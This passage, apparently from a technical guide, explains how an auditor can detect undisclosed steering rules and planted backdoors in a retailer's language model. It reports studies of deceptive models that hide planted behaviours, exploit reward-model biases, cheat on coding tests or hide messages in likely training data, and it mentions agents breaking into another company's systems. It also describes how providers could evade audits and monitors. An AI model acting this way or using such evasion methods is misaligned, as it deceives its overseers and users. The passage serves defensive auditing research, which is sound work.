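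She now has two unlabelled lists of numbers, p and q. To identify the trigger, she computes pᵀh for the archived messages and reads those with the highest and lowest scores, because a merged rule pushes towards the behaviour at one end and away from it at the other. If messages about broken kettles and cracked screens collect at one end, she has a good guess at the trigger. To identify the behaviour, she adds q to the activations for unrelated messages and checks whether the replies try to sell insurance. She can then test the rule as she would a declared one, and she should be just as careful about her label for it.

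Several rules merged into the same table are harder to separate. Two rules leave

D = α₁q₁p₁ᵀ + α₂q₂p₂ᵀ

and the decomposition returns two pairs of vectors that are always at right angles to each other. The real detectors may not be, in which case each recovered vector mixes the two. The auditor then knows that D contains at least two independent changes and which combinations of directions they use, but she has to work out from examples which trigger goes with which behaviour.

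### When subtraction fails

Without the original weights, the auditor has only the sum W + αqpᵀ. An ordinary table of weights already has thousands of singular pairs, and the planted pair may not stand out among them. A retailer can usually obtain the original weights if it built its assistant on a public model, but probably not if it rents a company's private model.

Further training on top of the rule also makes the rule harder to find, because the difference becomes αqpᵀ + E, where E contains everything the training changed. Training strengthens some directions much more than others, so E has large singular values of its own, and the planted pair may look like one more effect of training. If E were random instead, it would hardly matter. Independent changes of typical size e in a table of 4,096 by 4,096 have a largest singular value of about 2e × √4096, or 128e. A rule with a singular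 value of 1 would therefore still stand out if e were well below 0.008, which is about 30 times the typical change the rule makes to a weight.

Comparing activations can help where comparing weights does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The differences contained strong traces of the fine-tuning subject, even though the text was unrelated to it. If the retailer's supplier had fine-tuned the model on conversations about insurance, the auditor might find traces of insurance in its activations for a weather report. The method still requires the earlier version of the model, and the traces may be weaker if the supplier mixes in training data on many other subjects.

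Subtraction cannot detect a rule that exists only in the serving software. The software adds the vector each time a customer mentions a breakage, but the weights are identical to the originals, so D is zero everywhere. The auditor can find such a rule only by examining the running service.

### Neurons as small conditional rules

A planted rule with a threshold can also sit inside the weights, because part of every layer already has the right form. After the attention step, the activation passes through a set of units called neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron adds

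qᵢ × f(pᵢᵀh − bᵢ)

to the residual stream. It scores the activation against a direction pᵢ, passes the result through a function f that stays near zero for low scores, and adds a multiple of qᵢ. This is almost the LIMS formula, with a smoother function in place of the step. Someone could therefore plant a rule by overwriting a single neuron that the model hardly uses.

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or nearly 459,000 in all. Each acts as a small conditional rule that no engineer wrote, although it multiplies two scores together instead of using one. The auditor would have to tell a planted rule from all of these. If she has the original weights, she can list the neurons that changed and read the messages that activate each of them most. Otherwise, she might have to examine every neuron in the model.

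Researchers disagree about whether neurons are sensible units to examine, since a concept need not correspond to any one of them. Many instead use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons provide as sparse a description as these learned features, and use neurons to trace the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour. This makes neurons a more promising place to look than many researchers assumed. But circuit tracing starts from a known behaviour, and the auditor does not yet know which behaviour to trace. Ordinary fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour across many neurons, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

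### How AuditBench built its hidden behaviours

For most undisclosed rules, auditors will not have a copy of the model from before the rule was added to compare against, so researchers have tested more general ways of searching. *AuditBench* supplies 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for this purpose. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in most replies. Others are conditional, like the retailer's insurance rule. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but behaves normally with everybody else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests that the output will be used as training data.

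The team taught each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, which trains the model to behave as the documents describe.

Many of these models readily revealed their trained behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The team therefore used another model to generate prompts that drew out such replies, then rewrote the replies. It trained half the models only to imitate the rewritten versions and the rest with KTO, a method that also penalises the original replies. The KTO models revealed their behaviour less. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing disclosure give the 56 models.

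The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and change the target model's system prompt, and each set-up gave it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

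### Which tools helped the investigator

The tools that worked best did not look inside the model at all:

| What the investigator had, besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with an assisting model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with an assisting model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the reply's first words, with an assisting model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without the assisting model | 34.5–35.0% |
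| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| An honesty steering vector | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without marking anyone as user or assistant. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when continuing a document. The assisting model writes many varied prompts at once and returns all the results to the investigator. Without the assisting model, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs.

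Having the model write the user's next message worked particularly well for finding one conditional behaviour, favouring Anthropic researchers. The model with this behaviour wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained by imitation to conceal it. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped find it. The retailer's auditor could try this by having the assistant write a few thousand customer messages. If breakages come up much more often than in the archive, she should check what the assistant says about them.

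White-box tools helped with some models. By chatting with the easiest version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to regulation and AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 using text completion with an assisting model.

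Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Evidence can also distract the investigator. In 41 of 64 runs with transcripts from Petri, up from 17, the investigator found that a model gave in to users even when they were wrong, but discoveries of an animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37.

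The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. On models trained with synthetic documents, text completion with an assisting model found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These differences matter for steering rules because the most successful tools probably work by getting the model to produce text that resembles its training data. A merged rule comes from averaged activations, so there may be no documents or conversations about it for the model to reproduce. *AuditBench* contains no merged rules, so its results could easily overstate how well the tools would find them.

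Its makers point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training. Every target also had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knew there was something to find. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the same tools would lead an auditor to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

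### A better honesty vector

The honesty vector in the original benchmark did more harm than good because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, from April 2026, got much better results with a different vector and a different way of applying it.

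The researchers built the vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asked about it. They compared the model's activations when it told the truth with those when it avoided the question. The instructions for the two cases differed only in the last line, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

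They applied the vector through what amounts to a conditional steering rule, because it acts only on tokens that score below a threshold for honesty. If ρ is the token's score along the honesty direction and m is the threshold, one version of the method raises any lower score to

ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

If the threshold is 2 and α is 1, a token that scores 1 moves to 3, as far above the threshold as it was below. A token that scores 1.9 moves to 2.1, and one that scores 2.5 doesn't change. The other version moves every token below the threshold to the same target score.

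The paper reports that the investigator found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with either version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% with no steering. This result shows that an auditor should not reject a whole class of tools because one example performed badly.

It is less clear why the results improved. The new method used different examples, a different steering formula and layer 26 instead of layer 40, and the published comparison does not separate the effects of these changes. The baseline is also uncertain, because *AuditBench* puts the original honesty tool 11 points below plain chat on one of the two groups of models, which works out at about 29%.

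Both groups of models were trained on synthetic documents and were the easier kind to audit. On the same groups, text completion with an assisting model had already succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs without access to activations. With the better vector, steering therefore matched the best black-box tool on these models, but this doesn't show that it would work on the harder ones. The comparison also counts only discoveries, not false confessions, which were the main problem with the earlier vector.

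Still, the honesty vector came from the original Llama model and also worked on versions that others had fine-tuned, so the retailer's auditor could build such a vector in a trusted copy of the public model and apply it to the supplier's version. She should also ask the trusted copy the same questions with the vector applied, and treat any confession that appears in both models' answers as an effect of the vector.

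### Translating activations into text

The tools so far work best when the auditor has some idea of what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no question. They train one copy of the model to turn an activation into a short text, and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both learn from how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original:

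share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstruction from the text was no better than guessing the mean. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Text can score well even if a person can't understand it, so the researchers first trained both copies on written summaries. They also added a penalty that helps keep the text readable.

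Researchers have already used the method to trace one conditional behaviour that nobody intended. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The texts showed that the model's activations represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. For the retailer, texts that mention an insurance sale as soon as a customer writes "cracked" would be a similar clue.

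In a more formal test, an auditing agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. The model was trained on invented research about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the research claimed that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

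According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, agents with the new tool but no training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. This is a large relative improvement, but an auditor who relied on a single investigation would still miss the motive about six times out of seven. The tool did little to increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect the habits to a common cause, which is less useful to someone who hasn't noticed any yet.

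The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Texts from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the reward-model biases as a known phenomenon. Texts from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the known phenomenon. An auditor looking for an unknown rule cannot tell in advance which layer to read.

The texts also contain false statements. One text, for a two-line poem about a rabbit, quoted a sentence about a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such sentence. The auditor can check a claim like that against the prompt, but she can't check a claim about the model's intentions the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. One mention of insurance would therefore be weak evidence, but the same theme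 over ten tokens would justify a proper test.

The computation required limits how widely she can look. The tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a 20-token message at one layer produces about 10,000 tokens of text. Training the tool for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. Trained versions are available for several open models, so the retailer could skip this training if it uses one of them.

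Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put a planted trigger into words, even if the trigger can be detected directly in the activations. They call this speculative, and it did not prevent success in their own test. But the model in that test had been given text about its own behaviour, which supplied words for describing it. A merged steering rule might come without any such text.

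### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has run the longest programme of work on planted triggers. The programme, TrojAI, began in 2020 and covered image recognition, language and game-playing systems before adding large language models. A trojan here is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears, so an undisclosed steering rule written into the weights would count as one.

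*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways of finding trojans in a finished model. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of other models. In large, complex models, the trojan's traces become too faint to distinguish from normal variation. The retailer's auditor has one large model and probably no reference set, so this approach suits her badly.

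Trigger inversion starts with a suspected behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. With an image classifier, for example, a tester can take each possible label and search for a small pattern that makes the classifier give that label to almost any picture. If adding a tiny patch makes the classifier label almost any picture a speed-limit sign, the tester has probably found a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, though it needs much more computing power.

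The method is much harder to use on a language model. A classifier has a fixed list of labels to try, but an assistant could do almost anything, so the auditor has to guess the behaviour before she can search for its trigger. The trigger can also be abstract, such as the idea of a breakage or a customer who has complained twice, rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that such triggers and the number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models.

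Models can also develop triggers that nobody planted. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and somebody could exploit that shortcut just as they would a planted trigger. Similarly, a retailer's assistant might recommend insurance when customers mention breakages because its training examples included years of conversations with sales staff. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The effect on the customer is the same either way, so the auditor should report the behaviour first and consider intent later.

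Removing a trojan also remains an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could weaken one, but nobody could be sure that it was gone or that the model's ordinary performance was unharmed. A merged rule recovered by subtraction is an exception, because the engineers can restore the original table. If they can't restore it, they may have to replace the model.

As with AuditBench, these conclusions rest on models built for testing. In *Trojan force*, Sawers (2026) describes how researchers created large sets of clean and trojaned models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. IARPA says that the teams developed their detectors on specially designed data sets. A detector can learn the habits of the people who made the test models and may then miss a rule planted by somebody who works differently. Reese and colleagues report that methods seldom carried over from one kind of AI system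 to another without substantial extra work. The test models did, however, come with known answers for checking the detectors' results, which a real deployment never provides.

### How much a clean search is worth

Suppose the auditor thinks beforehand that there is a 5% chance of an undisclosed rule. If her search would find such a rule 58% of the time, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm, then a clean result reduces the chance to

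(0.05 × 0.42) / (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) = 2.2%

If the search would find an undisclosed rule only 22% of the time, as with the hardest models, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists only to 3.9%, so it should barely change her initial estimate.

She can better estimate how often her own search misses rules by asking a colleague to plant some in copies of the retailer's model. Some copies should have merged rules, some should have fine-tuned behaviours and some should be unchanged, and she should not know which is which. The unchanged copies show how often she finds rules that aren't there. If she finds all of 20 planted rules, she can be 95% confident of missing fewer than 14% of rules like those. But a more skilful or simply different opponent might plant a rule that she would miss every time.

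Better tools cannot entirely remove this limit on her search, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The retailer may make more progress by limiting what a hidden rule could achieve. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on where a model came from with filters and monitoring in use. A monitor that counts insurance recommendations by subject and product could show that they cluster around breakages, even if every search of the weights failed to find the rule.

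## Confirming that the audited rule is the one in service

Suppose the retailer's legal-advice rule passes its audit in March. In May, an engineer raises the strength from 1.7 to 2.5, and in June the provider adds a second rule that recommends insurance. The model's weights and version number stay the same, and nobody tells the customers or the auditor. Her report is still accurate about the March system, but customers are no longer using it.

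### Why an audit expires

An audit covers one combination of weights, vectors and settings. Further training can make the old vectors and threshold unreliable. The provider can also change the rule without changing the weights, which takes a few lines of code in Goodfire's interface. Camargo therefore argues that a finding about a model's bias is incomplete unless it gives the date and the deployment settings.

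Live services change without notice, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also made Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone noticed, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. None of these incidents involved steering, and Camargo presents no evidence that major providers steer in secret. But a changed steering rule would be harder for users to spot than a changed system prompt, because it leaves no text in the prompt to extract.

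### A signed record of the rule

The documents the auditor requested at the start can become a signed record of what she tested. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one number in the file produces a completely different string. Camargo proposes signing a record that contains the time, along with hashes of the weights, the steering policy, the sampling settings and the serving code.

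A steering rule needs more detail than this. The example below uses the settings Lee and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 8B, and its other values are invented.

| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Record | Legal-advice rule, version 3, signed by provider and auditor on 2 March |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit weights, hash 7b41… |
| Detector | Direction hash c09e…, layer 4, fires when the score is below 0.03 |
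| Time of check | Once, while the model processes the prompt |
| Behaviour vectors | Hash 52fa…, layers 17 to 24, strength 1.7 |
| All active rules | One rule, hash of the complete list e830… |
| Rest of the service | Hashes of the system prompt, policy documents, sampling settings and serving code |
| Test set | 300 legal requests, 600 near-miss prompts, 30,000 archived messages, hash 1d6c… |
| Results | The rule fired on 270 of the 300 requests, and the assistant declined and referred in 230 of those |
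| Expiry | 2 September, or any change to the entries above |

If the record covered only the legal-advice rule, the provider could add the insurance rule in June and every entry would still be correct, but the hash of the complete list would change whenever anyone added or removed a rule. Camargo also recommends a tamper-evident log of changes. For example, each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones.

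The record does not prove that the provider's servers load the files it describes. Attestation can help, because a processor with a protected area measures the software it loads and signs the result, which the auditor compares with the record. The method covers only what the processor measures. If the serving software reads the rule's strength from a database after it starts, somebody can change it from 1.7 to 2.5 without altering the measured code. The auditor should therefore ask the provider to include the rule's settings in the measurement.

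Proving every computation mathematically would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters.

### Rerunning the tests on the live system

Every week or so, the auditor can send the fixed test prompts through the ordinary customer interface and compare the scores, firings and replies with the record. Small differences are normal because computers round their results, and the order of addition affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but their order of addition can depend on how many other requests they are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt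 1,000 times, always chose the most probable token, and still produced 80 different outputs.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method that makes results repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that combines attested hardware with exact re-execution, so that two honest runs should match bit for bit. With a system like this, the auditor can require identical results. Otherwise, she should measure the normal variation during the audit. If a message always scored between 0.0208 and 0.0212 during the audit, a live score of 0.0260 would need an explanation.

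The auditor should be wary of looser standards. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that providers commit to a minimum match between an original output and its replay, and suggests 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose. It says the average match between different providers, 0.114, is well below even the prose threshold, but 0.114 is higher than 0.10. A retailer's assistant writes prose, so a substitute model could pass the check.

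The most useful prompts are those whose results would change if the system changed slightly. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can reverse their order. The auditor can do the same with the detector by including messages that score 0.029 and 0.031. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.028, the first message stops triggering the rule.

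Logs make some changes much easier to find. Suppose the rule is missing from one server in ten. If the auditor sends 50 requests that should all trigger the rule, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one reaches a server without it, and the logs would show that the rule didn't fire. If she had only the replies, she would see the success rate on these requests fall from 85% to about 77%, and she would need roughly 360 requests in each round for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

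She can also check the logs against the record. If a message scoring 0.031 triggered the rule, the installed threshold is not 0.03. Since the provider could edit the logs, she should run a sample of the logged messages through her reference copy and compare the scores. She should add fresh prompts to the fixed ones and send some from ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognised the test could apply the audited rule to the test prompts and something else to customers.

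### Changes that call for a new audit

If the provider changes only the threshold, the auditor doesn't have to start again, because she can recalculate the firing rates from the scores she already has.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or further training | The whole audit, with rebuilt vectors |
| New numerical precision, processor or serving software | Detector scores on the archived messages, and a sample of replies |
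| New system prompt or policy documents | Firing tests and replies through the complete service |
| New threshold | Firing rates, including those for near-miss prompts |
| New strength, behaviour vector or steered layer | All tests that force the vector on |
| Another steering rule | Messages that trigger both rules |
| Unexplained retest result or serious complaint | A targeted investigation, then whichever tests it affects |

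The contract should require the provider to report these changes before they take effect. The record also needs an expiry date, because customers' messages change even if the system doesn't.

### Checking a hosted model from outside

Many companies rent a model through an online interface, or API, and receive only text. Some buy this access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared 17 of these resellers with the official services and found significant differences in performance. Researchers have developed several ways to check whether a hosted model is the one its provider claims.

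Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use a trusted copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each reply is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider may use a different sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the z-values for all the replies sum to about zero. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest set-ups usually produce. For short replies from a Qwen model, the limit was 7 replies in 200.

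The test cost less than 16 US cents in API charges per audit of 200 requests. Its highest false-alarm rate across 26 ordinary honest services was 6.9%. When a provider secretly used another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected the substitution in the hardest setting, where the previous release of the same model gave long replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an earlier method that also aims to detect added prompts and fine-tuning. In Mei and colleagues' comparison on short replies, their adapted version of that method never detected the main substitute when it handled 10% of requests.

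Karvonen and colleagues get more precise results by controlling the randomness. A model usually picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same noise. Suppose the totals without steering are 4.1 for "You" and 3.9 for "I". If steering adds 0.5 to "I", the provider's model writes "I", while the auditor's copy writes "You".

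In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method reliably detected weights compressed to four bits within 300 tokens, but some smaller changes needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The auditor needs the weights, and the provider must let her set the seed. She can avoid needing the seed by setting the temperature to zero, but a dishonest provider could then run the correct model only for requests at that temperature.

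A second version of the method compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. But it can miss an undisclosed steering rule. A provider could generate a reply using the rule, run the unsteered model over the finished text, and send the auditor those activations, which would match her own perfectly.

Neither Mei and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues included added steering in their main experiments. The closest case is a service that openly adds its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* flagged this service in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The test can therefore detect an addition that leaves the weights unchanged, but this result may not hold for steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate tampering through activations separately from tampering through prompts.

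Conditional rules add another difficulty because they are usually off. In the earlier example with a million requests, the legal-advice rule fired on about 1.1%, so 200 ordinary requests would trigger it about twice. Even if both replies looked odd, the count would stay below the limit of 7. Chauvin and colleagues' method, which they used on 131 services, could also miss such a rule because it starts from random inputs, few of which would ask for legal advice. The auditor would need prompts on the rule's subject, which she doesn't know if the rule is undisclosed.

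The auditor should install the declared rule in her reference copy before using any of these methods. Otherwise, a referral to a lawyer that the rule correctly produces may look like evidence of tampering. She can measure the methods' sensitivity by changing the rule's strength or adding another rule in a second copy, then checking whether the methods detect the change.

### What each level of access can establish

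Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. In one experiment, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditing programs that received only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, access to the last hidden layer by 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer by 0.05.

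In another experiment, the programs had to recognise lies by four large language models. The AUROC was 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to hidden layers. More data made up for most of the missing access, though the best results needed both. Even with full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries mattered more than access.

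*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* used steering to test models in simulated court, credit, college-admission and medical decisions. The auditors removed explicit signs of a protected attribute, such as gender, from the text and then changed that attribute in the activations. The decisions often depended substantially on the attribute, even where tests that edited the text had suggested little or no bias. A different text-based test supported these findings, so the steering probably did not create the bias. The result still depends on whether the vector represents the concept it is labeled with.

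A copy of the model does not show what the provider's servers are running. An embedded auditor, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, may be able to check this.

| Question | Prompts and replies only | Copy of the weights and rule | Embedded, with access to live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule fire correctly? | Only as far as the replies show it | Yes, for any test message | Yes, including on real traffic |
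| Has anyone added another rule? | Only if it visibly affects a reply | Only if it is in the supplied files | Can compare live settings with the change log |
| Is this the audited system? | Statistical evidence only | No | Can check what the servers load |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to model internals and source code is very limited and depends on the developer's discretion.

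### Embedded evaluators in 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

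In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group.

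By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who welcomed this but said that six people could not audit a whole laboratory. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research came from a separate project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder who accepted that heavy redactions made that report harder for others to check.

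OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information.

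These arrangements may not help the retailer's auditor much. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on them, and model alignment. An evaluator could do this without checking an individual customer's steering rule. They also recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. The retailer could ask for the same in its contract.

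### What to tell users

If the retailer tells customers about the rule, some may find it easier to avoid, and how much easier depends on what the retailer publishes. A notice saying "This assistant doesn't give legal advice and will refer you to a lawyer" reveals little that a customer wouldn't learn from the first referral. It also helps a customer referred by mistake to recognise the error and ask for a member of staff. Publishing the detector's direction and threshold is riskier, because anyone with a copy of the model could reword a request until its score no longer triggered the rule.

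The retailer can test this by asking two groups to try to get legal advice from the assistant and describing the rule to only one group. If the informed group succeeds much more often, the rule needs a better detector or a second safeguard, since determined users would probably find the same wording eventually.

A reasonable compromise is for the provider to tell users what the rule does, give the auditor the full record, and publish only the record's hashes. Camargo suggests a similar public manifest, which would let authorised auditors check for changes without revealing the policy to everyone. However, someone could work out a short entry, such as a threshold, by hashing every plausible value until one matched, so the provider should add a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

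There is no comparable reason to hide the insurance rule, because customers who evade a sales pitch don't harm others. Camargo also proposes that users should be able to tell when a commercial interest has influenced a recommendation.

### Legal duties to disclose changes

The EU AI Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques when they distort people's behaviour and cause harm. Camargo says that undisclosed steering does not automatically violate this ban, because whether it does depends on the steering's purpose and effects. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations.

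Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues say the law defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not count. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

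As these sources describe them, none of these provisions specifically requires a provider to tell users or auditors that it has changed a threshold or added a steering vector. Other parts of the same laws might require this, as might consumer or advertising law, so the retailer should have a lawyer check the full texts. The retailer can also require the provider to give notice before changing any entry in the record, and to let the auditor rerun her tests before the change reaches customers.
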